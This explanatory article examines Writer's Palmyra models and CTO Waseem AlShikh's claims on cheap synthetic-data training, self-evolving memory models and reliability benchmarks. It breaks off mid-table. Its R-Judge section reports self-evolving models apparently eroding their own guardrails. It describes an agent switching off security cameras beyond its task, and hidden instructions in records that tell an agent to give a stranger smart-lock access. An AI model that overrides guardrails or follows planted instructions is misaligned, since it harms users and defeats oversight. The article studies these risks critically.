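# Waseem AlShikh of Writer: how he says AI models should be built, and where he thinks AI is heading

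## Palmyra X 004 and X5: training on synthetic data for about a million dollars

Waseem AlShikh is co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, a San Francisco company that sells AI software to large firms and trains its own language models. He and May Habib, Writer's chief executive, earlier ran Qordoba, a translation business. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, they turned Qordoba into Writer in September 2020 and raised $5 million in seed money that year. Writer's first product rewrote a client's text in the client's house style. The company now sells agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in other software.

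Writer's models are called Palmyra. The general-purpose flagships are Palmyra X 004 (October 2024, later renamed X4), X5 (April 2025) and X6 (August 2026). Palmyra Med, Fin and Creative are for health care, finance and creative work, and anyone can download the small Palmyra-mini models, released in September 2025.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. It stores what it learns in its parameters, adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of its size. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which usually takes most of the computing. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour with much less material, such as sample instructions with good answers, or pairs of answers that people have ranked. Both stages run on GPUs, processors that many developers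 rent by the hour, so a "training cost" is often just the number of GPU hours multiplied by the hourly rate.

### The claims

CNBC reported the cost of training X 004 on October 9, 2024, the day the model was released, in a story that NBC Philadelphia also ran as *AI startup Writer, currently fundraising at a $1.9 billion valuation*. Writer put the cost at about $700,000, "including the data and GPUs", and CNBC compared this with an estimate of $4.6 million for an OpenAI model of similar size. In an interview with VentureBeat that month, AlShikh gave a less precise figure of "below a million dollars in GPU time for something above 100 billion parameters", which doesn't include the cost of data.

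In *Synthetic data*, a January 2025 article on Writer's website, AlShikh (2025) wrote that the company had trained X 004 "entirely on synthetic data", meaning text that a model has written or rewritten.

The figures for X5 come more from Writer than from AlShikh. Writer's press release, which Amazon (2025) published because its cloud service was going to offer the model, gives a training cost of "just $1 million in GPUs". Matan-Paul Shetrit, Writer's product director, repeated the figure in SiliconANGLE's *Writer announces Palmyra X5 LLM with 1M-token context window* (2025). He also said that Writer had used synthetic data for all of the training, though the release describes the training only as "with synthetic data".

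### Rewriting text and stopping early

AlShikh told CNBC that Writer makes its synthetic data by converting real, factual text into a cleaner and more clearly structured form, and that it does not train on "fake or hallucination data." He described the steps to Krietzberg in *Smaller but deeper*, an interview for the newsletter The Deep View a month after the release. Writer downloaded, sorted and cleaned real text, used a 7-billion-parameter model to restate it more plainly, and trained X 004 on the restatements. In its press release, Writer credits an in-house model called Instruct-Adapt-X with producing structured training data. In his January article, AlShikh adds a step he calls "verified data augmentation," in which Writer tests whether the synthetic text keeps the properties of the real text behind it, but he does not describe the tests.

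The reasoning is sensible enough. Web text is repetitive and badly organized, and training costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens. If a model learns more per token from clean text, it can reach the same skill with fewer tokens and less money.

Writer also saves money by stopping training once the returns fade. Shetrit told VentureBeat in April 2025 that this cuts costs significantly, and traced the practice to a 2023 Writer paper, *Becoming self-instruct*. In it, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues asked how long a model must train before it answers instructions instead of continuing them. Given the fragment "What if", a raw pretrained model tends to complete the sentence, while a chat model responds with a clarifying question. The team assembled 7,340 instructions, about half of them cut off midway, and trained a classifier to label each response as an answer or a continuation. The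 Instruction Following Score is the share of responses labeled as answers. LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, scored 0.34 and GPT-4 scored 0.88.

They then trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on a set of about 410,000 sample conversations. The score levelled off at 0.9 to 0.95 after roughly 8,000 of them, or 2% of the set. Further training still changed the content of the answers. For example, the models became less likely to state a preference between cats and dogs. The authors conclude that models learn the format of an answer early, and that a developer who wants only the format can stop training at that point.

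This result is about post-training, which costs much less than pretraining. By Writer's own figures, X5 went through 4 trillion tokens of text in pretraining and 80 billion in fine-tuning, so even if early stopping had removed fine-tuning altogether, it would have cut the text processed by only about 2%. Writer may well watch for diminishing returns in pretraining too, as Shetrit's wording allows, but the 2023 experiments don't show how much that saves.

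### What $700,000 buys

A rough calculation can help check whether the price is believable. If Writer rented Nvidia H100 chips, the standard training GPU of 2024, at $2 an hour, $700,000 would buy 350,000 GPU-hours. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but real training runs use only part of that capacity. Assuming 40%, each chip would do 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the whole budget would buy about 5 × 10^23.

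A standard rule says how far this goes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 consists of 2 operations per parameter to read a token and predict the next one, and about 4 more to correct the parameters afterwards. The budget covers about 0.8 trillion tokens for a model of 100 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion for 73 billion parameters, and a little under 0.6 trillion for 150 billion. These amounts are well below the 4 trillion tokens that Writer reports for X5, but they are enough to pretrain a model. So the claim is arithmetically possible, and it fits AlShikh's account of a model that learned from less text.

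The comparison with OpenAI is much weaker. CNBC did not name the model that cost $4.6 million, but the figure matches one that Fortune (2024) attributes to the cloud provider Lambda and to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so under the assumptions above, training it again in 2024 would have cost around $440,000, less than X 004. Most of the gap CNBC reported therefore comes from the fall in computing prices between 2020 and 2024, and very little of it can be credited to Writer's methods. A fairer comparison is with the average in Hugging Face's *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, about $18 million for the final training run of notable models between 2022 and 2025. X 004 is cheap by that standard, though the average includes models far larger than Writer's.

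The size of X 004 is also unclear. VentureBeat and Krietzberg give 150 billion parameters, and AlShikh said "above 100 billion". But *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a Writer paper published that May that AlShikh co-wrote, lists Palmyra-X4 at 73 billion. Writer may have replaced the model under the same name between October and May, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. If 73 billion was right all along, X 004 was less than half the size of GPT-3, which makes its low price easier to believe and less remarkable.

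The cost of GPU time also leaves out other expenses, including making the data, though that is perhaps not the largest. If a 7-billion-parameter model reads 1.1 trillion tokens and writes as many, at 2 operations per parameter per token, the job takes about 3 × 10^22 operations. That costs some $40,000 at the same rates, or four times as much if the chips run at 10% of their peak, which is plausible because generating text uses them less efficiently. Failed runs, experiments and data licences add to the total, as do salaries for a research team that grew from 6 people to 15, according to *WRITER scales distributed AI model training using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, a customer story from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

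### Writer's disclosures about X5

Writer has disclosed much more about X5. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades AI developers on 100 points of disclosure, and the companies averaged 40.69. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the index's file on the company, contains Writer's answers about X5 and the graders' marks, which total 72. A mark means only that Writer gave an adequate answer, not that anyone audited the numbers.

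Writer lists three kinds of data: public material from the internet, material licensed from third parties, and synthetic text from an internal model. Two other answers suggest that the first two were not just raw material for the third, as they would have to be if the training was entirely synthetic, as Shetrit stated. Writer describes filtered web crawls as a source of human-written data for general language comprehension, alongside human-authored financial reports, health records and legal filings. It also says the primary purpose of the synthetic data is to fine-tune the model for business fields. If the synthetic text was used only for fine-tuning, it made up about 2% of the text in X5's training, though the word "primary" leaves room for other uses. Either way, Writer describes X5 as trained only partly on synthetic data. The index did not cover X 004, so it can't be used to check AlShikh's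 statement about that model.

On size and cost, Writer's answers are these:

| Item | Writer's answer for X5 |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 456 billion, of which 50 billion are active for any one token |
| Pretraining text | 4 trillion tokens, 82% of it in English at the level of all text |
| Final training run | 1.2 × 10^24 operations |
| All computing, including experiments | 3 × 10^25 operations |
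| Time on chips | about 4 weeks on 512 GPUs, or 340,000 GPU-hours |
| Cost of building the model | $7–8 million, of which $6 million went on computing |

The total and active parameter counts differ because the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The cost rule uses only the active parameters, which is how such a large model can be cheap to train.

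The 340,000 GPU-hours would cost $680,000 at $2 an hour and just over $1 million at $3, so the advertised $1 million appears to be the cost of the final run. The whole project cost seven or eight times as much. Quoting the final run isn't improper, since other developers do it too, but a firm that wanted to copy Writer would need the larger budget.

The operation counts are harder to accept, because fitting 1.2 × 10^24 operations into 340,000 chip-hours would require every chip to sustain about 9.8 × 10^14 operations a second, practically the H100's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. Writer also says in one answer that some of the chips were A100s, an older type about a third as fast, but in the next that all 512 were H100s. At a realistic 40% of the H100's maximum, the stated hours give only 5 × 10^23 operations, enough for about 1.6 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. Faster 8-bit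 arithmetic on an all-H100 cluster could explain the difference, but Writer does not mention using it.

The total including experiments fits even less well. At the rates used here, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost around $42 million, or about $17 million if the chips never idled, but Writer reports $6 million. Either the operation count is much too high or the reported cost is too low. The figures for the final run are more consistent, with a cost between roughly $0.7 million and $1.7 million whether calculated from the hours or the operations.

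Writer states that X5 "is not dependent on or derived from any model". This matters for the price because, by Hugging Face's estimate, fine-tuning somebody else's model can cost about $10,000, while training one from scratch can cost about $10 million. Writer does build some models by fine-tuning. According to Writer's *Palmyra Mini* model card, the company fine-tuned that model from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for download. A second member of the family started from an Nvidia model, according to Writer's *Introducing the Palmyra-mini family* (2025). These are small models that Writer openly labelled, and they are no evidence about the origins of X 004 or X5. They do mean that the Palmyra name alone doesn't tell a buyer who did the pretraining, a question that also arises with X6.

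### The four myths, and model collapse

AlShikh's January 2025 article is his fullest defence of synthetic data. It disputes four "myths": that such data is of poor quality, that it is fake, that a model cannot learn from it alone, and that it is risky. He answers the first two by saying that good checking makes synthetic text at least as useful as human text, and that synthetic text keeps the substance of the data it replaces.

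His second answer conflates two kinds of synthetic data. His example is a set of credit-card transactions with realistic statistics but fictional names, dates and amounts. Writer's pipeline, as he describes it elsewhere in the same article, instead rewrites true statements and is supposed to keep them true. Invented transactions do no harm in a fraud detector's training set, but a language model could learn an invented date as fact. The credit-card example therefore doesn't support the practice he is defending.

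On the third myth, he claims more than his evidence supports. He says that Writer trained X 004 without real data, but he supports the general point by saying that synthetic data can replace up to 80% of real data with no loss. That claim is about mixtures, and the remaining 20% may be what makes them work. He also doesn't describe the experiment behind the number. His main evidence is X 004 itself, but several of the five strengths he lists, such as its 128,000-token context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and its connection to a customer's stored documents, have little to do with where the training text came from.

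The benchmark scores are better evidence. At its release, Writer reported that X 004 scored 78.76% on Berkeley's test of tool calling, which checks whether a model chooses the right software function and fills in its inputs correctly. Krietzberg reports 59.49% for the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Writer also reported 86.1% on HELM Lite, a broad set of tests from Stanford, which put the model in the top ten. These were strong results for October 2024, but they are now dated. The tool-calling lead was also provisional, since Writer's launch post, *Introducing actions with Palmyra X4* (Julien, 2024), called the scores "early results" and noted that the leaderboard had yet to list the model. Seven months later, Bensal and colleagues ran X4 on a different set of function calls, where it got 79.9% right on the first try, against 73.7% for Qwen2-72B and 66.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. That is a real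 lead over open models of similar size, but a smaller one than the launch figures suggested. These scores also can't isolate the effect of synthetic data. To measure that, Writer would have to train the same model on the original text and on the rewritten text and compare the two, and AlShikh reports no such test.

The fourth myth involves model collapse, the decline of models that train repeatedly on model output. In a simple example, a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats. Each fit slightly underestimates the spread, because a finite sample tends to miss the extremes. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/100 each round, so about 61% is left after 50 rounds. In language, the extremes are rare facts, unusual phrasings and minority usages. If a phrase drops out of one generation's text, it is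 missing from the next generation's training set, and nothing in the loop can restore it.

AlShikh accepts that the danger is real and recommends continually mixing in new, real data. This works in the toy case, where the expected variance stops falling and settles above 95% of its starting value if 20 of every 100 numbers come from the original curve. A language model is much more complicated than a bell curve, so this result doesn't establish whether 20% is the right share for Palmyra. It does show why a steady minority of real data can be enough to stop the decline, and why his advice doesn't fit well with his claim that models can do without such data.

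Writer's pipeline, as AlShikh describes it, avoids this kind of loop because it starts from real text each time and rewrites it once, so the losses from one model need not pass to the next. Even a single rewriting can do damage, though. A 7-billion-parameter model will sometimes misstate its source and will tend to smooth out odd but informative wording, so the quality of the data depends heavily on checks that AlShikh does not describe. The losses could still compound if the web pages that Writer downloads were increasingly written by models, or if the rewriting model had been trained on earlier rewritten text.

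This also limits X 004's value as evidence. By AlShikh's own account, its synthetic training text was based on real text that Writer had downloaded. The model may have depended on all of that real text even if it was never trained on it directly.

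## Self-evolving models: learning after release

Even a model that is cheap to pretrain stops learning when its training ends. If a client launches a product a month later, the model has no information about it unless someone retrains the model or supplies the facts with every request. In *Introducing self-evolving models*, AlShikh (2024) proposed instead a model that stores new information while people use it. He published the post on November 20, 2024, six weeks after the release of X 004, and wrote that Writer had spent six months on the design.

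### A memory in every layer

The design modifies the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the information the model has computed about it so far. A mechanism called attention compares each token's vector with the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix information from the other tokens into the vector.

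AlShikh adds a memory pool to each layer, so attention can draw on both the memory and the current text. The model also gives unfamiliar input an uncertainty score and learns first from the input that scores highest. A self-update step then merges the new information into the pool.

In his example, a user asks for a product page for a new phone, the NovaPhone, and mentions its "adaptive screen brightness". The model is uncertain about this feature, so it flags the feature and stores it while writing the page. It can then use the fact in later requests without a reminder.

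A score based on unfamiliar words could miss a new link between familiar ones. In this example, the new fact is that the NovaPhone has adaptive brightness, but phones have had that feature for years, so the words should be fairly predictable to a language model. Uncertainty also doesn't distinguish new truths from new falsehoods. If the user wrote that the NovaPhone's battery lasts a year, the model would probably flag that too.

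AlShikh gives no equations, but a similar design had appeared nine months earlier. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MEMORYLLM*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 7,680 memory vectors in each of its 32 layers, about a billion numbers in all. To store a passage, the model processes it together with the K newest vectors in each layer's pool and keeps the last K vectors that come out. It makes room by deleting K old ones at random. If the pool has N slots, the expected share of an old memory that survives t updates is

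(1 − K/N)^t

If each update replaces 1% of the pool, about 37% of a memory is left after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. The model went through nearly a million updates without breaking down, but the memories from early updates were lost long before the end.

Wang and colleagues also tried merging old and new memories, which is closer to what AlShikh describes. They found that merging often damaged both, sometimes so badly that the model could not fully recover what it had just stored, so they deleted memories at random instead. Writer may have found a better way to merge, but AlShikh does not explain it.

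The Information reported Writer's claim that the model updates its parameters after release. The claim is compatible with a memory pool, since Wang and colleagues count the pool's stored vectors as parameters too. In their design, the original Llama parameters stay fixed while the pool changes.

### Higher scores on the same test

AlShikh's main evidence is that the model's scores rose each time it was tested on the same benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics to general reasoning. HFS Research's *Writer's self-learning LLM highlights new emphasis on cutting the costs*, an undated analyst note, reports that accuracy rose from 25% to 75% within three test cycles.

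A model with a memory should do better on a test it has already taken, so the rise shows that the model stored something, but not that it got better at mathematics or reasoning. A program that knows nothing could produce a similar rise on a test with four options per question if it were told only which of its answers were wrong after each round. It would guess at random, keep its right answers and never repeat a wrong one, so its expected score would be 25% in the first round, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. The match with Writer's figures may be a coincidence, since HFS Research does not name the test or its format, but the example shows that such a rise requires little learning.

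The feedback the model received between rounds also matters, but AlShikh does not report it. The model could look up the correct answers if they were stored in its memory. Improvement without any feedback would be much more interesting and harder to explain. Testing the model on new questions that need the same skills as the ones it learned from would help show whether it had done more than memorize answers. Recall alone would still be useful to a company that wants its agents to remember product facts, but AlShikh makes the broader claim that such models become more accurate over time.

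### The R-Judge result

AlShikh also reported that his self-evolving models scored only 21.3% on R-Judge, a safety benchmark, when learning from web data, compared with 66.7% for what he calls traditional methods. He takes this as a sign that the models had learned to override the guardrails built into them during training.

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) measures only whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour by another AI agent. It contains 569 records of agents at work, of which 300 are unsafe. In one, a user leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras as well. The model under test reads the record, writes an analysis and labels the agent's actions safe or unsafe. Nobody asks the model to do anything harmful, and the benchmark excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules.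 *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on safety monitors, also treats R-Judge as a test of whether a model recognizes risks.

AlShikh does not name his metric. The benchmark's main one is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model flags 40 records as unsafe and is right about 36. Its precision is 90%, but it has caught only 12% of the 300 unsafe records, so its F1 is 21%. A model can therefore get AlShikh's score by calling nearly everything safe. In the original study, the ordinary Vicuna and Mistral models did about as badly, scoring between 17% and 29%, though they had not been given a memory that could override anything. Random guessing scored 51%. If the 66.7% is also an F1 score, it isn't impressive either, because labelling every record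 unsafe would score 69%.

So a fall from 66.7% to 21.3% means the model became much less able, or less ready, to spot danger. Weakened guardrails could be the cause, but so could a memory full of irrelevant web text, or a shift towards answering "safe". To tell these apart, Writer could send the model the same harmful requests before and after it learns, and count the refusals. It could also repeat the test with vetted material instead of web data, which would show whether the problem is the memory itself or what goes into it.

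The benchmark's records offer a better argument for AlShikh's caution. In 414 of the 569, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a note telling it to give a stranger access to a smart lock. An ordinary model loses that text when the conversation ends, but a model that learns from what it reads might keep the instruction and act on it later, perhaps for another user.

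AlShikh responded by restricting the models to internal testing and developing new guardrails for models that learn during use. This seems right given that result, whatever caused it.

### After the announcement

Writer either ended its restriction to internal use or made exceptions to it. HFS Research, writing soon after the company's November 2024 funding round, reported a trial with two customers. It said the design adds 10–20% to the initial cost of training but saves money later by avoiding retraining. It also said the memory can hold five to six years of updates for a typical company. HFS Research gave no results from the two customers and recommended limiting the technology to controlled internal uses.

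Patience (2025), an analyst at The Futurum Group, wrote in *Can Writer’s Self-Evolving Models Redefine How Enterprises Deploy AI?* that the concept "remains to be proven at scale". Patience also described X 004 as having the self-evolving architecture. That conflicts with AlShikh's post, because X 004 was already on sale when he ruled out public use of any self-evolving model.

AlShikh presented the idea again in a 2025 video. On the video's web page, titled *Agentic AI in the enterprise*, Writer promises models that "get smarter the more you use them" but gives no measurements.

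ZenML's *Enterprise-Scale LLM Deployment with Self-Evolving Models and Graph-Based RAG* summarizes a conversation in which he gave more detail to Harrison Chase, head of the agent-software company LangChain. Writer had already shown the models in London in early 2025. AlShikh was aiming for 99–100% accuracy on tasks with many steps, where he said ordinary approaches often fall to 20–30%. He now emphasized that the model checks whether its answer was right and, if not, tries again and stores what it needs to avoid the same error. Over thousands of similar requests, it should settle on correct behaviour.

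This depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. In the same conversation, AlShikh said that when Writer tried using Palmyra to grade Palmyra, the verdict was "always everything is great". If the model marks a wrong answer as correct, nothing prompts it to try again, and it may store the error as a success. He does not explain why self-reflection would avoid the problem Writer had with self-grading.

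Writer's August 2026 launch announcement for Palmyra X6 does not mention self-evolving models, and the company does not appear to have published a technical paper on the architecture. Outsiders can't check how the memory works or whether Writer solved the guardrail problem.

Writer's researchers have kept working on memory, though without AlShikh as an author. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tests three commercial products that save snippets of past conversations and add them to later prompts. The researchers simulated users who held a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when given the full earlier conversation, and in 41.2% when given the snippets saved by one product, Mem0. The products tended to record the user's claim and drop the assistant's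 correction. When the stored belief was true, memory corrected 72–87% of initially wrong moral answers. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) reports that a plain prose summary of the conversation misled models less often than any of the three products.

These products store text outside the model, so the study doesn't test AlShikh's design. But a model with a memory pool also needs a way to select what to keep, and an uncertainty score would pick out inputs like a user's confident mistake about the NovaPhone.

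### Reflect, Retry, Reward

*Reflect, Retry, Reward*, a 2025 paper by Bensal, AlShikh and colleagues, describes a way to train models to improve through their own mistakes. The researchers give a model a task and check its answer automatically. If the answer is wrong, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, the researchers reward the model for the reflection.

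The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a reward more likely in future. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of outputs and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight reflections lead to a correct second attempt, those two each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six each get about −0.6. Training then makes successful reflections more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The team set the advantage to zero for every token outside the reflection, including the correct answer itself, because they wanted the model to learn how to reflect rather than how to do one particular task.

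They used two tasks, function calling (tool calling) and number puzzles. A function call counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. A puzzle answer must combine the given numbers to reach a target; for example, (4 × 23 − 73) × 4 makes 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The 72-billion-parameter models did not have this training.

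| Model and task | First try, before | First try, after | Two tries, before | Two tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B, function calls | 66.4 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-2-72B, function calls | 73.7 | – | 76.6 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, puzzles | 6.0 | 34.9 | 10.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, puzzles | 31.7 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, puzzles | 45.2 | – | 49.9 | – |
| Palmyra 1.7B, puzzles | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 38.6 |

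On each task, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that task scored less than a point higher than a model ten times its size that had not been trained on it, so it's safer to call the two level. Matching a much larger model is still useful to a company that wants to run one task cheaply. The method doesn't always work. Llama-3.2-3B could not learn to correct its function calls.

The gains on the first try are surprising, because the model has not yet written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the training may have improved reasoning in general, but their own checks give this little support. On four general benchmarks, including two of mathematics, most scores moved by less than a point, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost about two points on each mathematics test. The researchers rightly cite these results as evidence that the models forgot little, but better general reasoning should have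 raised the scores. It seems more likely that the models mainly got better at the tasks they had practised. The team left transfer between tasks to future work.

The paper and the 2024 proposal both involve a model learning from experience, but in the paper the developer does the training before release, and the model's parameters then stay fixed. The reflections help with that training, and the model keeps no store of them. The method also needs an automatic check of success, which exists for code or arithmetic but not for, say, a product page. A developer could in principle apply the method to failures collected from real use, but would still need the check. The paper cites earlier findings that models cannot reliably identify their own errors without outside verification, while AlShikh's account to Chase requires that they can.

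*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran the method alongside plain GRPO, which rewards correct answers directly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding reflections scored higher on all six mathematics tests, including 67.2% against 47.4% on grade-school problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored lower on five of the six. The paper promotes a rival method, so the comparison warrants some caution, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the model's size and may be largest when the model is weak.

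### Other ways to learn from experience

An MIT paper, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), is closer to AlShikh's 2024 idea. It describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and fine-tunes itself on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An earlier training phase rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers.

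The base model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, while SEAL's notes raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). This is better evidence of learning than a repeated benchmark, because the model studied the passage and not the questions. But when the team gave SEAL one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. Testing a single set of notes during training also took 30 to 45 seconds and required questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on this work and points out that a model could in principle rewrite any part of its own system, though both studies let it choose only training data and settings.

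Other researchers leave the model unchanged and improve the text it is given. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to read records of a second model's attempts and write general instructions for tasks that neither had seen. The second model, whose parameters never changed, got one try at each task. The trained instruction-writer beat an untrained one on most of the new kinds of task. Agents in Microsoft's *EvoLib* similarly turn their experience into a library of reusable knowledge and keep revising it. Such lessons are easier to manage than a memory pool, because a person can read them and delete a bad one.

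Work on memory inside the model also continues. *Delta N-gram* (October 2026) describes a small network of about 4 million parameters that adds new evidence to a lookup table built into a language model. It stores the evidence as a separate patch, leaving the original table intact, and doesn't retrain the model. This is close to what AlShikh proposed two years earlier, but the paper spells out the steps. The small network works only with the model and table it was trained on, so a developer would need to train another for each new model.

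## FailSafeQA and Palmyra X6: claims of reliability for business use

Writer sells to companies in finance, health care and other fields where an invented figure can do serious harm, so its leaders promise reliability as well as low cost. When Palmyra X6 came out in August 2026, AlShikh said in Writer's press release that the company had spent five years on the "efficiency, reliability, and governance" that regulated firms need. Habib went further, claiming that Palmyra models do not hallucinate, or present made-up statements as fact, according to the AI news site Data Phoenix. Analytics Vidhya, a data-science site, quotes her as promising that Writer's newest model at the time would "never create anything factually incorrect". On both sites she credits the models' architecture, but neither site explains how an architecture could guarantee this.

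Data Phoenix also reports Habib saying that when Palmyra does hallucinate, users can easily tell, because Writer's software highlights text that has no source. Habib thus concedes that hallucinations happen, and promises only that the software around the model will make them easy to spot. That weaker promise is much more plausible. But highlighting only helps if somebody reads the output before acting on it, and Writer advertises that X6 can work unattended for up to eight hours.

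### FailSafeQA

FailSafeQA, a test that AlShikh co-wrote, gives a better idea of how often a Palmyra model makes things up. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Expect the Unexpected*. It has 220 questions about the annual reports of American public companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions and reference answers, and the team kept only those that passages in the reports supported. About 83% of the questions ask for a fact or explanation, and the rest ask for a piece of writing, such as a blog post.

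The researchers gave 24 models each question in its original form and then with typical user mistakes. They misspelled it, cut it down to something like a search query, or put it in lay terms, as in "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" They also kept the original question but changed up to 10% of the report's characters to imitate a bad scan. A good model should still answer in all these cases. Finally, they attached the wrong report or none at all. A good model should then decline and explain what is missing.

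Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded every response from 1 to 6, and a grade of 4 or more was a pass. Robustness is the share of questions for which a model passed all five answerable versions. Context grounding is the share of unanswerable cases in which the model properly declined. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Original question | Robustness | Declines with wrong report | Declines with no report | Context grounding | Combined score |
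|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Kamble and colleagues sum up the results by noting that Palmyra-Fin was not robust in 17% of cases, while o3-mini fabricated information in 41%, but these are different kinds of failure. On robustness, o3-mini did better, failing in 10% of cases. Palmyra-Fin was clearly better at declining, failing to do so properly in 20% of unanswerable cases compared with o3-mini's 41%. Still, a 20% failure rate on Writer's own test is hard to reconcile with a model that never hallucinates. Palmyra-Fin's rate was 35% on writing tasks, which matters because Writer's customers use its models to write.

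The combined score weighs robustness (R) against grounding (G):

score = (1 + b²)RG / (b²G + R)

With b = 1, this is the F1 formula used for R-Judge. Kamble and colleagues chose b = 0.5 to favour models that decline when they should. For Palmyra-Fin, the numerator is 1.25 × 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.83 and the denominator is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.83 = 1.03, which gives 0.81. The same calculation for o3-mini, with R = 0.90 and G = 0.59, gives 0.63.

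Setting b to 0.5 gives grounding four times the weight of robustness. That is a reasonable choice for finance, where a confidently invented answer usually does more harm than a request to upload the file again. Palmyra-Fin would still lead o3-mini unless b were above about 2.2, which would give robustness nearly five times the weight of grounding. Its lead over Qwen2.5-32B is much less secure. At b = 1, the Qwen model is slightly ahead (0.82 to 0.81), and the two models' grounding results differ by fewer than ten responses out of 440.

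The combined score could understate Palmyra-Fin's advantage in a well-built product. The model did worst when no report was provided, but as Kamble and colleagues point out, ordinary software can catch a failed upload before the question reaches the model. Software can't easily tell that a user has attached the wrong report, and in that case Palmyra-Fin declined to answer 95% of the time, more often than any other model.

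Writer created the test that its own model, Palmyra-Fin, won, and the test covered the field the model was built for. A language model graded the answers, but it had the reference answer and the relevant passage, which makes grading easier than answering. The grader was a Qwen model, so any bias towards other Qwen models would have lowered Palmyra-Fin's ranking. Writer published the questions, prompts and settings, so others can repeat the experiment. The larger problem is that the results are old. The competitors included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a buyer in late 2026 can't use the results to choose a model.

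### How Writer built Palmyra X6

Writer had advertised X 004 and X5 as models it trained for about a million dollars or less, but it started X6 from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are active for any one token. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026), which AlShikh co-wrote, says Writer chose this approach because a company that wants a model to excel at a few things can now often post-train a strong existing one instead of running the whole training process itself.

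The training set consists of synthetic trajectories, which are records of an agent's plans, tool calls and final answer. To make one, Writer has a teacher model complete a task, then removes the answer, the figures and the inputs to each tool from the record. A student model gets the remaining outline and does the task itself with working tools. A judge model compares the student's answer with the teacher's, and a filter discards attempts that copied the outline. A wrong answer could still get through if the student repeats the teacher's mistake.

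Du and colleagues call the set of trajectories "relatively small" but don't give its size. In one experiment, a stricter filter kept 37% of the trajectories, or 240, which implies a starting set of about 650. If the final set was a similar size, one pass through it in batches of 16 would update the model about 40 times. Even if every trajectory were the maximum 65,536 tokens long, 650 of them would contain 43 million tokens, about 1/90,000 of the number used to pretrain X5.

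With so little data, there is a risk that the model learns the examples and loses other skills. Writer's method, anchored supervised fine-tuning, tries to prevent this by minimizing

loss = −average(P × log p) + 0.1 × KL

p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the example, and P is the same number used as a fixed weight. A token given a probability of 90% gets ninety times the weight of one given 1%, so unlikely tokens can't dominate the training. KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of GLM 5.2, and the loss increases with that distance.

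X6 is therefore a light adaptation of GLM 5.2. Most of what it can do must come from Z.ai's work, though Writer may well have chosen its examples skilfully.

### Nine tests without the base model

Writer's main evidence for X6 is its average on nine evaluations, which cover skills such as retrieving documents, using tools, delegating to other agents and following a brand's voice. The company designed them around its customers' work. The press release gives these scores and prices:

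| Model | Average score | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.87 | $2 | $8 |
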